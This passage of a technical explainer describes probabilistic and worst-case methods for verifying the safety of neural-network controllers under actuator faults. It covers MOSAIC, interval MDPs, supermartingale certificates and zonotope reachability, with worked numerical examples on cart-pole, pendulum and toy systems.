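No starting point has a failure probability that high. A sticky first action leads to failure only from points below 0.5, and a normal action followed by a sticky one leads to failure only from points at 0.5 or above. The calculation adds the two risks because the box has no information about which half a point came from.

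Cutting the starting box at 0.5 separates them. The next table shows the transitions from the lower half.

| Steps left | Box | Command | Normal action (0.8) | Sticky action (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [0, 0.5) | left | [−1, −0.5), safe | [−2, −1.5), unsafe |
| 1 | [−1, −0.5) | right | [0, 0.5), safe | [1, 1.5), safe |

The bound is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. From the upper half, both outcomes of the first step are safe, so both need a second step.

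| Steps left | Box | Command | Normal action (0.8) | Sticky action (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [0.5, 1) | left | [−0.5, 0), safe | [−1.5, −1), safe |
| 1 | [−0.5, 0) | right | [0.5, 1), safe | [1.5, 2), unsafe |
| 1 | [−1.5, −1) | right | [−0.5, 0), safe | [0.5, 1), safe |

The bound is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16. Both bounds are exact because every box in the last two tables is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The bounds match the probabilities for the points 0.25 and 0.75.

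A box that contains 0 also shows why the model needs choices. The policy divides [−0.5, 0.75) into [−0.5, 0), where it commands right, and [0, 0.75), where it commands left. The same calculation gives 0.2 for the first piece and 0.36 for the second, so the bound for the whole box is the larger value, 0.36. The true worst case is again 0.2.

### Refinement

To refine its results, MOSAIC splits the starting boxes whose bounds exceed the acceptable probability, as the example did when it cut the starting box in half. It then rebuilds the part of the model that follows from the smaller boxes and solves it again. It stops when every starting box passes, or when the remaining boxes are smaller than a set size.

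If the acceptable probability on the line is 0.25, the box [0, 1) fails the check, but both halves pass after one cut. If it is 0.18, the upper half passes and the lower half fails. Every point in the lower half has a true failure probability of 0.2, so further cuts cannot make it pass. MOSAIC cannot detect this and keeps cutting until the boxes reach the minimum size.

### Results on the pendulum and the cart-pole

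Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two tasks from OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium. In the first, the controller must keep a pendulum upright by applying a rotational force to the left or right. The state consists of the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. The force is too weak to bring the pendulum back once it leans too far, so a run ends when the pendulum passes a threshold angle. The second is the cart-pole.

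The researchers trained new policies with sticky actions, at the same probability of 0.2 as in the worked example, so that the policies could learn to cope with them. Each policy was a deep Q-network, the neural-network form of Q-learning, with three layers of 64 units. Training lasted 6,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

| | Pendulum | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 |
| Horizon | 7 steps | 7 steps |
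| Boxes in the first model | about 160,000 | about 75,000 |
| Boxes after 50 refinements | about 225,000 | not reported |
| Time | about 50 minutes | about 30 minutes |

These are the largest models that Bacci and Parker report, and they built them on a four-core desktop computer with 64 GB of memory.

On the pendulum, MOSAIC gave a bound of zero for a large part of the starting region, mostly where the pendulum leans to the right. Bacci explains that the policy favours the left action and tends to keep the pendulum tilted slightly to the right. The 50 refinements lowered the bounds in many other places, some of them to zero.

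On the cart-pole, most of the starting region had a bound close to zero, but Bacci reports a few outliers as high as 0.33. The researchers measured these results by volume, so they can state what share of the starting region has a bound below any chosen threshold. That share is a probability only if starting states are spread evenly over the region. If they are, averaging the bounds by volume gives an upper bound on the failure probability of a random start. On the line, an even spread over [0, 1) gives a bound of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.18.

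The cart-pole has twice as many state variables as the pendulum but needed fewer than half as many boxes, so the number of variables alone doesn't determine how many boxes are needed. The size of the starting region and the number of places where the policy changes its command also matter. Over seven steps, sticky actions can turn one starting box into at most 255 boxes, including the original, if MOSAIC cuts none of them. Most of the 160,000 boxes must therefore come from dividing the starting region and cutting boxes where the command changes.

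### How long is seven steps?

Neither the paper nor the README of *SafeDRL*, phate09's public repository of the experiment code, states how much time one step represents. The standard Gym cart-pole updates 50 times a second, according to Imperial College London's interactive guide *Why CartPole?*. If Bacci and Parker kept that setting, each step lasts 0.02 seconds and the guarantee covers 0.14 seconds. Gym's standard pendulum has a step of 0.05 seconds, which would give 0.35 seconds, but their pendulum uses different commands and ends a run differently.

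These conversions to seconds are uncertain because, in another chapter of the thesis, Bacci trained and verified cart-pole policies with steps of both 0.02 and 0.001 seconds. With the shorter step, seven steps would last 0.007 seconds. Sticky actions also affect the conversion. If all seven actions stick, the plant moves for 14 steps, or 0.28 seconds at the standard 0.02-second step.

Even 0.28 seconds is short for this task. With the masses and lengths that Imperial College London lists, a pole that starts at rest with a lean of 3 degrees and receives no push leans less than 3.5 degrees after 0.14 seconds, well below the 12-degree limit. A full 500-step episode lasts 10 seconds, so the verified horizon covers 1.4% of it.

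The probability of failure alone isn't enough to chain several seven-step guarantees together, because a run may avoid failure for seven steps and finish in a state from which the next action causes failure. The verifier would also have to show that the final boxes lie inside a region it has already checked.

### What a bound of zero proves

A bound of zero means that no path through the finite model leads to a failed box. Every starting state in the region is therefore safe for seven steps, provided that the model of the plant is correct and sticky actions are the only faults.

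For these starting regions, MOSAIC has proved safety against every possible pattern of sticky actions, so the result doesn't depend on the 0.2 probability that an action sticks. Changing that probability changes how likely each path is, but not which states it reaches. The same proof holds if half the actions stick, if they stick in bursts, or if an opponent chooses the worst moments. It also covers the run in which all seven actions stick, which has a probability of only about 0.000013 under the original fault model.

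Bounds above zero depend more on assumptions about the faults. A bound of 0.05 holds only if each action sticks independently with probability 0.2. If faults are more common or come in bursts, the true probability of failure may be higher than the bound.

### What a high bound leaves open

A high bound may reflect a dangerous policy or coarse boxes. MOSAIC doesn't compute lower bounds, so the outliers of 0.33 on the cart-pole could be close to the true probability of failure or far above it. Bacci and Parker leave lower bounds to future work.

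The minimum over the choices in the same model is not a lower bound on the true probability of failure. The first table of the worked example has only one choice at each step, so the minimum and maximum are both 0.36, while the true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.16. The error comes from counting partly unsafe boxes as failed, and taking the minimum does not remove it. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar warning about their later method, which uses interval MDPs to handle randomised policies. They add that the minimum can still help guide refinement.

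To get a valid lower bound, we can count a box as failed only if it lies entirely inside the unsafe region, and take the minimum over the choices. For [0, 1) this gives 0, so the true probabilities lie between 0 and 0.36. This gap is wide, so the box is worth cutting. After the cut, the lower bounds are 0.2 for the lower half and 0.16 for the upper half. These equal the upper bounds, so refinement can stop. If the acceptable probability of failure were 0.18, the lower half couldn't pass, because its lower bound is 0.2.

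A simpler check uses the recursion for single states to calculate the exact failure probabilities of a few states in a box with a high bound. With sticky actions and seven steps, this requires following at most 128 runs per state. The highest result is a lower bound on the worst case in the box. On the line, checking x = 0.25 alone shows that the worst case for [0, 1) is between 0.2 and 0.36. If one of the cart-pole outliers contained a state with a failure probability of 0.3, engineers would know that the policy is at fault. If every sampled state had a probability of zero, the high bound would more likely be due to coarse boxes, although a dangerous state could still lie between the samples.

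### Longer horizons and other faults

Bacci reports that every attempt to go beyond seven steps ran out of time, because the number of boxes grows exponentially. If the pendulum's 160,000 boxes only doubled with each further step, 14 steps would need about 20 million. Each box also gets larger as over-approximation builds up, which makes it more likely to touch the unsafe region and to need cutting.

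Listing individual states is no easier. Bacci compared MOSAIC with a method that enumerates every state to three decimal places. The comparison stopped at six steps because enumeration took more than five hours beyond that. Enumeration also leaves the states between the listed values unchecked.

Bacci calls sticky actions a reasonable model of old, malfunctioning actuators. But the experiments included no other fault, so they don't show how the policies would perform with weak or dead motors.

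Controllers might be easier to verify under some of those faults. If a motor can break only once and never recovers, then over seven steps it can break at any one of them or not at all, which gives eight fault patterns instead of 128. Over 200 steps there would be 201 patterns, whereas sticky actions would give 2²⁰⁰. Cutting the boxes where the policy changes its command would still take a lot of computation, but the number of fault patterns would no longer grow exponentially with the number of steps.

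Katz and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, studied neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Like Bacci and Parker, they over-approximate the policy, check a probabilistic model and use state abstraction to reduce the error. But their probabilities come from a random model of how the aircraft move, so their guarantees cover uncertain motion rather than actuator faults.

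## How do later methods handle randomised policies and longer runs?

MOSAIC works only for policies that always issue the same command in the same state, and its experiments stopped at seven steps. Many training algorithms instead produce randomised policies, which give each command a probability, such as 70% left and 30% right, and then choose one at random using those probabilities. Randomness helps a policy explore during training and cope with states it can only partly observe.

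MOSAIC splits each box into pieces until the policy issues a single command throughout each piece. With a randomised policy, the probability of "left" may rise continuously from 0.6 at one edge of a box to 0.8 at the other. Smaller pieces narrow this range, but the probability still varies within each one, so the verifier can't give the transition one exact probability.

### Interval MDPs

In their 2022 paper, Bacci and Parker solve this problem with an interval MDP, in which each transition has lower and upper bounds on its probability. At every step, the solver picks the probabilities within these bounds that make failure most likely.

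Suppose that across a box the policy goes left with probability 0.6 to 0.8 and otherwise goes right. Failure follows with probability 0.1 after left and 0.3 after right. The two extremes are:

- 80% left: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14
- 60% left: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18

Every state in the box therefore has a failure probability between 0.14 and 0.18. In a longer run, 0.1 and 0.3 would be upper bounds for the next boxes, so only the upper bound of 0.18 would remain valid.

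The chosen probabilities must add up to 1. Taking the upper bound for both commands, 0.8 for left and 0.4 for right, would give 0.20, which is too high. The proof in Bacci and Parker's appendix uses these invalid values, but the theorem still holds because a state's true command probabilities lie within the bounds and add up to 1, so the solver's maximum can't be lower than the result they give.

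### Bounding the network's probabilities

The network's last layer gives each command a score z, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With two commands, the probability of left is

p(left) = e^z(left) / (e^z(left) + e^z(right)).

Bacci and Parker find the lowest and highest score of each command in a region by mixed-integer linear programming. This is optimisation under linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, a variable s that is either 0 or 1 records whether a ReLU is on or off. For a ReLU with input x and output y, and a large constant M, the constraints are

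0 ≤ y − x ≤ M·s and 0 ≤ y ≤ M·(1 − s).

The output equals the input if s = 0 and is zero if s = 1. This describes the ReLU exactly, whereas Planet's inequalities also allow outputs that a ReLU can't produce. The exact description is slow to solve because the solver may have to try many combinations of on and off units. Bacci estimates that it is orders of magnitude slower than the network analysis in MOSAIC.

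Softmax isn't linear, so the verifier applies it after the optimisation. The upper bound on p(left) combines the highest score for left with the lowest score for right. If left scores between 0.4 and 1.4 and right always scores 0, p(left) lies between about 0.6 and 0.8, as in the example.

These bounds can be too wide because the solver optimises each score separately. Suppose the score for left is between 1 and 2, the score for right is between 0 and 1, and the score for left is always exactly 1 higher. The true probability of left is 0.73 everywhere, but the computed range is 0.5 to 0.88.

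The formula printed in the paper uses 1 minus the lowest score of each other command, apparently a misprint for the lowest score itself. If two commands both score 0, each has a probability of 0.5, but the printed formula gives an upper bound of 0.27.

### Refinement by entropy

The verifier cuts a region until no command's probability varies by more than a chosen threshold. Each round has three steps:

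1. Sample 1,000 states in the region and ask the network for its command probabilities.
2. If the sampled probabilities already vary too much, cut the region. Otherwise, compute the bounds by optimisation and cut only if they are too far apart.
3. To place the cut, sort the samples along each permitted direction and find the point that best separates high probabilities from low ones. The measure is cross-entropy, which is low when the probabilities are near 1 on one side and near 0 on the other.

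Sampling affects only the position of the cuts. The optimisation computes the final bounds, so an unlucky sample can slow the analysis but can't make the result unsound.

The regions can be boxes, octagons (which add diagonal sides) or other template polyhedra, whose sides face directions from a fixed list. A weakness of this refinement is that it cuts regions based on how much the policy's probabilities vary inside them, not how close they are to unsafe states. Bacci found large regions that the procedure never cut because the probabilities inside them hardly changed. When such a region touched an unsafe state, the failure bound rose sharply.

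### Results for randomised policies

Bacci and Parker tested the method on three tasks. In the first, a paddle can hit a ball downward to keep it from coming to rest. The second is adaptive cruise control, where a car must not hit the car ahead. The third is a pendulum that the controller can push left, push right or not push. The table shows the loosest and tightest bounds on the failure probability across the reported settings.

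| Task | Horizon | Loosest bound | Tightest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, large starting region | 20 steps | 0.63 (30 minutes) | 0 (33 minutes) |
| Adaptive cruise control | 7 steps | 0.62 (29 minutes) | 0.031 (152 minutes) |
| Pendulum | 6 steps | 0.057 (71 minutes) | 0.057 (69 minutes) |

On the ball task, octagons proved that the policy could not fail within 20 steps, so the bound of 0.63 from boxes was entirely due to over-approximation. Much of the error came from a shortcut that merges a new region into an earlier one that contains it. Without it, boxes gave a bound of 0.006 but took 91 minutes.

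The horizons are still short. On the pendulum, seven steps took longer than the three-hour limit. Bacci's cruise-control model uses 0.1-second steps, so seven steps would cover 0.7 seconds. The worst permitted start is 3 metres behind the lead car, closing at 4 metres per second. In 0.7 seconds, the car would close only 2.8 of those 3 metres unless it accelerated.

### Adding actuator faults

None of these experiments included actuator faults. Bacci and Parker treat the policy as the only source of randomness, though they note that their earlier fault models would be easy to add.

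In the worked example, we can do this by averaging over the faults after each command. Suppose actions stick with probability 0.2, and a left command leads to failure with probability 0.05 if the push is normal and 0.3 if it sticks. The average failure probability is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.1, the value used above.

Interval MDPs could also help when engineers know a fault's probability only roughly. If an action sticks with probability between 0.1 and 0.3, the model can include that range directly. The solver can pick a different value at each step, so the bound also covers a fault rate that drifts within the range.

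Such ranges can come from data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) replaces single transition probabilities with confidence intervals. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) learns an interval MDP from a dataset when the plant's equations are unknown. Its guarantee comes with a second probability, the chance that it is false because the dataset was misleading. A bound based on measured fault rates would need the same qualification.

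### Exact answers for discrete models

If the model has finitely many states, a verifier can work with individual states instead of regions or intervals. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker start from one initial state and get the policy's command probabilities there. They add to the model every state that a command with nonzero probability can lead to, and repeat this for each new state. The probability of each transition is the policy's probability for the command multiplied by the model's probability for the outcome. If the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3 and "up" leads to state 2 with probability 0.2, this contributes 0.06 to the probability of moving to state 2. Storm, a program similar to PRISM, then computes the probability of failure.

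The method only queries the network, so the network can be any size, and the horizon can be unlimited. In the game Avoidance, an agent on a grid must dodge two moving obstacles. Gross and Spieker built a model with 15,625 states and 892,165 transitions in about 22 minutes and found that the policy collides within 100 steps with probability 0.84. The game also has a "slickness" setting, the probability that the agent stays in its cell regardless of the command. This is effectively an actuator fault, and the method handles it like any other random transition.

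On another game, Crazy Climber, the probability of ever colliding was 1 for the randomised policy and 0 for a version that always takes the most probable command. Proving the simplified policy safe would therefore not show that the randomised policy, the one that actually runs, is safe.

The method needs a discrete model to give exact results. It can't handle the cart-pole's continuous state unless someone rounds it to a grid, and the answer then holds only for the rounded model. It also requires a finite set of commands and a memoryless policy. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) still works in this setting. It analyses treatment policies on a discrete model of patients, and can leave out the states that a policy never reaches.

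### Proofs for unlimited time

For deterministic policies without random faults, Bacci's thesis also describes a way to prove that a system with a continuous state space will always stay safe. The verifier over-approximates the set of states reachable after one step, then two steps, and so on. If a new set lies inside the earlier ones, the system can never leave them. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state either, the system is safe for unlimited time.

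For the toy cart that moves from x to x − x², checking one step is enough. If it starts between 0 and 1, its next position is between 0 and 0.25, which is inside the starting range, so it never leaves that range.

On the cart-pole, boxes and octagons over all the variables failed to prove any policy safe. Bacci then removed the limit on the cart's position and tracked only the pole's angle and angular velocity. With this change, the verifier proved three of six policies safe with steps of 0.02 seconds, and four with steps of 0.001 seconds. Each attempt had a limit of 300 seconds, so the remaining policies may also be safe. For cruise control, 20 of 22 policies passed with perfect sensors, but only five with small sensor errors.

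Bacci considers this approach unlikely to work for randomised policies. Softmax gives every command a probability above zero, so in at least one possible run the policy keeps pushing the same way until the pole falls. The thesis covers deterministic policies with either sensor noise or actuator faults, and randomised policies without faults, but not randomised policies with actuator faults.

### Certificates

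A certificate can bound the probability of failure over unlimited time without following the run step by step. It is a function V that assigns a number to each state and meets three conditions:

- V(x) is never negative.
- V(x) is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From every safe state, the expected value of V after one step is at most V(x).

The probability of ever failing from a starting state x₀ is then at most V(x₀). If each run is stopped as soon as it fails, the expected value of V never rises, so after k steps it is still at most V(x₀). V is at least 1 in the runs that have failed and at least 0 in the others, so the probability of failure within k steps is at most the expected value of V, and therefore at most V(x₀). This holds for every k, so the bound applies to runs of any length.

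These functions are called supermartingale certificates because a supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) uses the same conditions on a different scale. V must be at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − p) in unsafe states, where p is the required probability of staying safe.

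The fault distribution enters through the third condition. With the fault model F from earlier, the expected next value is

Σ F(π(x))(w) · V(f(x, w)),

where w again stands for an action sequence. For sticky actions with probability 0.2, the condition becomes

0.8 · V(f(x, a)) + 0.2 · V(f(f(x, a), a)) ≤ V(x), with a = π(x).

When a motor has random effectiveness λ, verification requires averaging V(f(x, λπ(x))) over all values of λ, so certificates don't need a finite set of actions. A randomised policy requires a second average, over its commands.

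### A certificate for a failing motor

Suppose a cart on a slope rolls 1 metre towards an edge at every step. The policy always commands a move of 2 metres uphill, but at each step the motor delivers no force with probability 0.2. The cart therefore moves 1 metre away from the edge with probability 0.8 and 1 metre closer with probability 0.2. It fails when its distance d from the edge falls to 0 or below.

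The function V(d) = (1/4)^d is a certificate. It is always positive, and at least 1 when d is 0 or less. A working motor divides V by 4 and a failed one multiplies it by 4, so the expected next value is (0.8/4 + 0.2 × 4) · V(d) = V(d). From 3 metres or farther, the probability of ever going over the edge is at most 1/64, or about 1.6%.

If the motor fails with probability 0.3, the expected value rises by a factor of 0.7/4 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.375, so the certificate is invalid. A new certificate, (3/7)^d, gives a bound of about 8% from 3 metres. If faults come in bursts, V must also depend on whether the motor is currently working.

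### When failure is certain in the long run

The cart on the slope can stay safe forever because it tends to move away from the edge. Many controlled systems can't stay safe forever. If n faults in a row cause failure from any state, and each step has an independent fault with probability p, every block of n steps has at least a pⁿ chance of failure. Over unlimited time, failure is certain, so no certificate can bound its probability below 1. The same is true if a permanent fault eventually occurs and always leads to failure.

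One solution is to go back to bounding the probability of failure over a finite number of steps. If the expected value of V rises by at most c per step, the probability of failure within k steps is at most V(x₀) + ck. With a starting value of 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the bound for 200 steps is 0.03. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) uses neural networks to find certificates for finite horizons.

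Another solution is to end the task at a goal. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) prove that, with at least a required probability, a system reaches a target without first entering an unsafe state. The certificate for this guarantee is a neural network, and the method can check an existing policy or train a new one. It suits tasks that end, such as docking a spacecraft, better than tasks that continue indefinitely, such as keeping a pole upright.

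### Training and checking certificates

Finding V by hand is rarely possible for a neural controller. *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to represent V on a grid of states, then checks whether it meets the required conditions. If the check fails, the method adds the violating states to the training data, makes the grid finer and repeats.

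Checking a finite grid of states can also cover the states in between if V, the plant and the policy have known limits on how fast they change. The conditions must then hold at each grid point with a margin large enough to cover the gap between points. Zhi and colleagues assume such a limit for the policy, but a cart-pole policy that jumps from a full left push to a full right push doesn't have one.

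Reward martingales are functions that bound the expected total reward rather than the probability of failure. For an upper bound, the function's current value must be at least the reward for one step plus the function's expected next value. The tests covered the cart-pole and three two-variable tasks, with random sensor noise but no actuator faults. On the cart-pole and one other task, the bounds closely enclosed the average rewards from 200 simulated episodes per starting state.

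With the usual cart-pole reward of +1 per step, such a bound limits the average length of an episode but doesn't give the probability of failure. If the reward were instead 1 on entering an unsafe state and 0 otherwise, the expected total would equal that probability. The calculation could model actuator faults as changes to the executed action instead of the observed state.

Later work returned to safety. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) trains certificates for both finite and unlimited horizons, and reports that the results depend heavily on how well the certificate is trained. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) builds on the certificates of Žikelić and colleagues and also checks them on a grid.

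The number of state variables remains an obstacle. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for a pendulum and 100 million for a cart-pole. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which studies systems in continuous time, scales better than earlier methods but has a practical limit of around five dimensions. If the same limit applied here, a cart-pole would be within it, but adding a three-step actuator delay would bring the number of state variables to seven and exceed it.

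Reinforcement learning may already produce useful candidate certificates, because many algorithms estimate a value function, the expected future return from each state. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove that with a suitable reward, a constant minus this function is a valid certificate for a policy that meets its requirement with probability 1. The theory covers continuous states, but the experiments used a small grid world in which the researchers could calculate the value function by solving equations. A neural network's estimate would contain errors, so a verifier would still have to check the certificate's conditions.

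The exact failure rate of an actuator is often unknown. Mallik and Žikelić handle this by adding the rate to the state as a variable that never changes, so that one certificate covers a range of rates. For the cart on the slope, V(d, p) = (p/(1 − p))^d works for every failure probability p between 0 and 0.5. Their software finds polynomial certificates automatically, but they have tested it only on random walks, not on neural controllers.

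## How can safety be proved against every fault within a stated range?

The probabilistic bounds described so far depend on how often faults occur. Worst-case verification needs only a range of possible faults, such as a worn motor that still delivers at least half of the commanded force. It treats every fault in the range as possible at every step.

The fault model now gives each command u a set V(u) of actions that the actuator might execute, without probabilities. For the worn motor, V(u) contains λu for every λ between 0.5 and 1. If R(t) is the reachable set at step t, the next one is

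R(t + 1) = {f(x, v) : x in R(t), v in V(π(x))}.

As before, the system is safe if none of these sets contains an unsafe state up to the horizon.

If a machine has several actuators, the proof needs a fault range for each. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025), which designs a controller that adapts to faults, gives the k-th actuator an effectiveness η_k between η_min and 1. The controller does not require a value for η_min, but verification does. According to the paper, a controller that stabilises the healthy machine may no longer keep its tracking error bounded when faults and disturbances occur, so a proof for the healthy machine does not cover the faulty one.

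### One step of the loop

The verifier starts with a box of possible states and repeats four operations:

1. Bound the commands that the network can issue in the box.
2. Apply the fault set to find the range of executed actions.
3. Put the box and the actions through the plant's equations, and compute a new box that contains every possible next state.
4. Check whether the new box overlaps the unsafe region. If it doesn't, continue from the new box. If it does, cut the starting box and try again.

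Each new box contains every state that the faulty system can reach, so a run of successful checks is a proof.

MOSAIC uses separate boxes for normal and sticky actions because it has to add up their probabilities. A worst-case verifier can cover all the faults with one box, so the number of boxes doesn't have to double at every step, but that box is larger.

### A one-variable example

Suppose the plant obeys x′ = 1.2x + λu and the policy commands u = −0.5x. Without control, x grows by 20% per step. With control, the next state is

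x′ = (1.2 − 0.5λ)x.

A healthy motor (λ = 1) multiplies x by 0.7 and the weakest permitted motor (λ = 0.5) multiplies it by 0.95. The state therefore shrinks under every fault in the range, even if λ changes at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, it lies within about 0.60 of zero after ten steps.

Interval arithmetic gives a very different result:

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
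|---|---|---|
| x | −1 | 1 |
| Command u = −0.5x | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Executed action λu | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2x | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| Next state | −1.7 | 1.7 |

The box grows by a factor of 1.7 per step and reaches about ±202 after ten steps. Reaching 1.7 would require x to be 1 in the plant and −1 in the policy at the same time. The same calculation with a healthy motor also gives 1.7, so the fault range doesn't cause this error.

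Refinement solves the problem here by cutting the starting region into ten pieces of width 0.2. In the piece from 0.8 to 1, 1.2x lies between 0.96 and 1.2 and the executed action lies between −0.5 and −0.2, so the next state lies between 0.46 and 1. The other nine pieces also lead to states between −1 and 1. This proves that the system never leaves the starting region. Cutting each of the cart-pole's four variables into ten pieces would produce 10,000 boxes.

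The other solution is to substitute the policy into the plant's equation before computing any ranges. This gives the factor 1.2 − 0.5λ, whose range from 0.7 to 0.95 is exact.

The formula also shows that the loop is unstable if λ is constant and below 0.4, because the factor then exceeds 1. At λ = 0.3, x grows by 5% per step. A short drop below 0.4 may be harmless, because one step with a dead motor and one with a healthy motor together multiply x by 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84. But a verifier that allows λ = 0.3 at every step must also cover the case in which the motor never recovers.

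### What different sets keep track of

Bouvier and Ornik define a zonotope as a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a factor that can take any value from −1 to 1. Two quantities that share a factor vary together, so zonotopes, unlike intervals, record linear dependence between quantities.

In the example, let x = α, where α is such a factor. The command is then −0.5α, and a healthy motor gives 1.2α − 0.5α = 0.7α, which is exact. The fault range needs a second factor, β, with λ = 0.75 + 0.25β. The next state is

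x′ = 0.825α − 0.125αβ.

An ordinary zonotope can't include the product term αβ, so the verifier replaces it with a new factor γ. The result, 0.825α − 0.125γ, lies between −0.95 and 0.95. Repeating this multiplies the bound by 0.95 at every step, so after ten steps the bound is 0.60 instead of 202.

Shared factors can also distinguish a constant fault from a varying one. The cart in the earlier example moved out by λ and back by λ, with λ between 0.6 and 1. We can write λ as 0.8 + 0.2β, with β between −1 and 1. If the fault is constant, both moves use the same β, so they cancel and the cart returns to exactly 0. If the fault varies, the second move has its own factor, and the final position lies anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4.

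Polynomial zonotopes keep products such as αβ, so they can track a constant λ through many steps. Xie and Alanwar (2026) explain in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that sums and products of these sets are exact. Functions such as the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve common in neural networks, require approximation.

A Taylor model approximates such a function by a polynomial and adds an interval that bounds the error. For tanh(x), another S-shaped curve, the polynomial could be x − x³/3. The error is at most 0.004 if x stays within 0.5 of zero, 0.095 within 1, and 1.63 within 2. Adding the next term of the series, 2x⁵/15, raises the maximum error within 2 to about 2.64.

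Adding terms to a Taylor series doesn't help because the series describes a function near one point and may diverge farther away. In Xie and Alanwar's illustration, a degree-10 Taylor enclosure of 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1 was about 30 million times wider than the true range. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which fits the function over the whole interval, gave an enclosure only 1.3 times as wide as the true range. This difference matters for faulty actuators because a wide range of faults produces wide sets of states.

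Xie and Alanwar's method returns either PROVEN or UNKNOWN. Changing the type of polynomial turned some UNKNOWN results into PROVEN ones, so the controllers in those cases were already safe in the model when the result was UNKNOWN.

### Bounding the network and the plant together

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) uses linear bounds on a neural network's command, because the network has no formula as simple as −0.5x to substitute into the plant's equation. A method called CROWN computes two linear functions of the network's input. Within the current set, one is never below the network's command and the other is never above it.

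The plant in their main method is linear:

x′ = Ax + Bu + c + ω.

Here A and B are known matrices, c is a known input and ω is process noise, which can take any value within fixed bounds at each step. The verifier replaces u with its linear bounds and then finds the highest and lowest possible value of each state variable. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. For boxes, a direct formula gives these values.

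Suppose CROWN shows that a network's command lies within 0.1 of −0.5x, and that ω lies between −0.05 and 0.05. In the one-variable example with a healthy motor, the next state is then within 0.15 of 0.7x. If the current state x is between −1 and 1, the next state is between −0.85 and 0.85. Bounding the command separately from x would ignore how the command depends on x and give a wider range, from −1.85 to 1.85.

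Everett and colleagues measured this effect on a simple two-variable system over five steps. Their error measure compares the area of the computed set with the area of a box around simulated states. Analysing the network and plant separately gave an error of about 650,000, compared with 1,590 for the joint analysis. Splitting the starting region into 16 pieces lowered the error to 34, and the calculation still took less than 0.3 seconds.

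They also analysed a quadrotor with six state variables, subject to sensor and process noise. The method took 0.11 seconds to compute bounds on the quadrotor's motion over 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight. The bounds cover the worst noise at every step.

However, the method requires exact values of A and B, and Everett and colleagues leave uncertain matrices to future work. Weakening an actuator multiplies its column of B by an unknown factor λ, which makes B uncertain.

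### Which faults can a disturbance represent?

Engineers can still represent a weakened actuator as process noise. The executed action is λu = u − (1 − λ)u, so the missing force acts as a disturbance. In the one-variable example, this disturbance is at most 0.25 while x lies between −1 and 1, and the system becomes

x′ = 0.7x + d, with d between −0.25 and 0.25.

The bound on the distance from zero is 0.95 after one step and 0.915 after two, and it approaches 0.83. This proves that x stays between −1 and 1, but not that it shrinks towards zero. The fixed range for d allows a push of 0.25 even when x is close to zero, where the policy commands almost no force and a fault can therefore remove almost none. Recomputing the range of d from the current box at every step restores the factor of 0.95.

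Process noise can represent an added bias exactly. It can also represent a late command, by treating the difference between the old command and the new one as a disturbance. This difference is small if the policy changes its commands gradually. If the policy switches from full left to full right, the difference is twice the motor's maximum force, and a proof is unlikely to succeed.

A stuck motor is a poor fit for the same reason. If it is stuck at c, the disturbance is c − u, which can also reach twice the maximum force. A verifier that treats this disturbance as independent of the command would include executed actions of up to three times the maximum force, which the motor can't produce.

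It is better to model a motor stuck at a value c as a separate mode, in which the plant obeys x′ = f(x, c) and the policy's command has no effect. If c is unknown, the verifier uses a range for it. The motor can get stuck at any time, so the analysis of this mode has to start from every state the healthy system can reach.

Suppose that the motor in the one-variable example can stop delivering force, that x starts between −0.5 and 0.5, and that any x more than 1 from zero is unsafe. The healthy loop keeps x within 0.5 of zero, so this is where any outage begins. With a dead motor, x grows by a factor of 1.2 per step:

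| Steps without force | Largest possible distance from zero |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 1.04 |

The system therefore tolerates an outage of up to three steps. Two healthy steps then bring x back within 0.5 of zero, after which the system can tolerate another. A single disturbance range applied at every step could not express this limit on the length and spacing of outages.

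### Invariants and shields

The regions that Bacci used to prove safety for unlimited time, which the system can't leave, are called inductive invariants. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a region with a function E:

- E(x) is at most 0 in every starting state.
- E(x) is above 0 in every unsafe state.
- E(x′) is at most E(x) for every possible step from x to x′.

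These conditions resemble those for supermartingale certificates, but the last one must hold for every possible outcome rather than on average.

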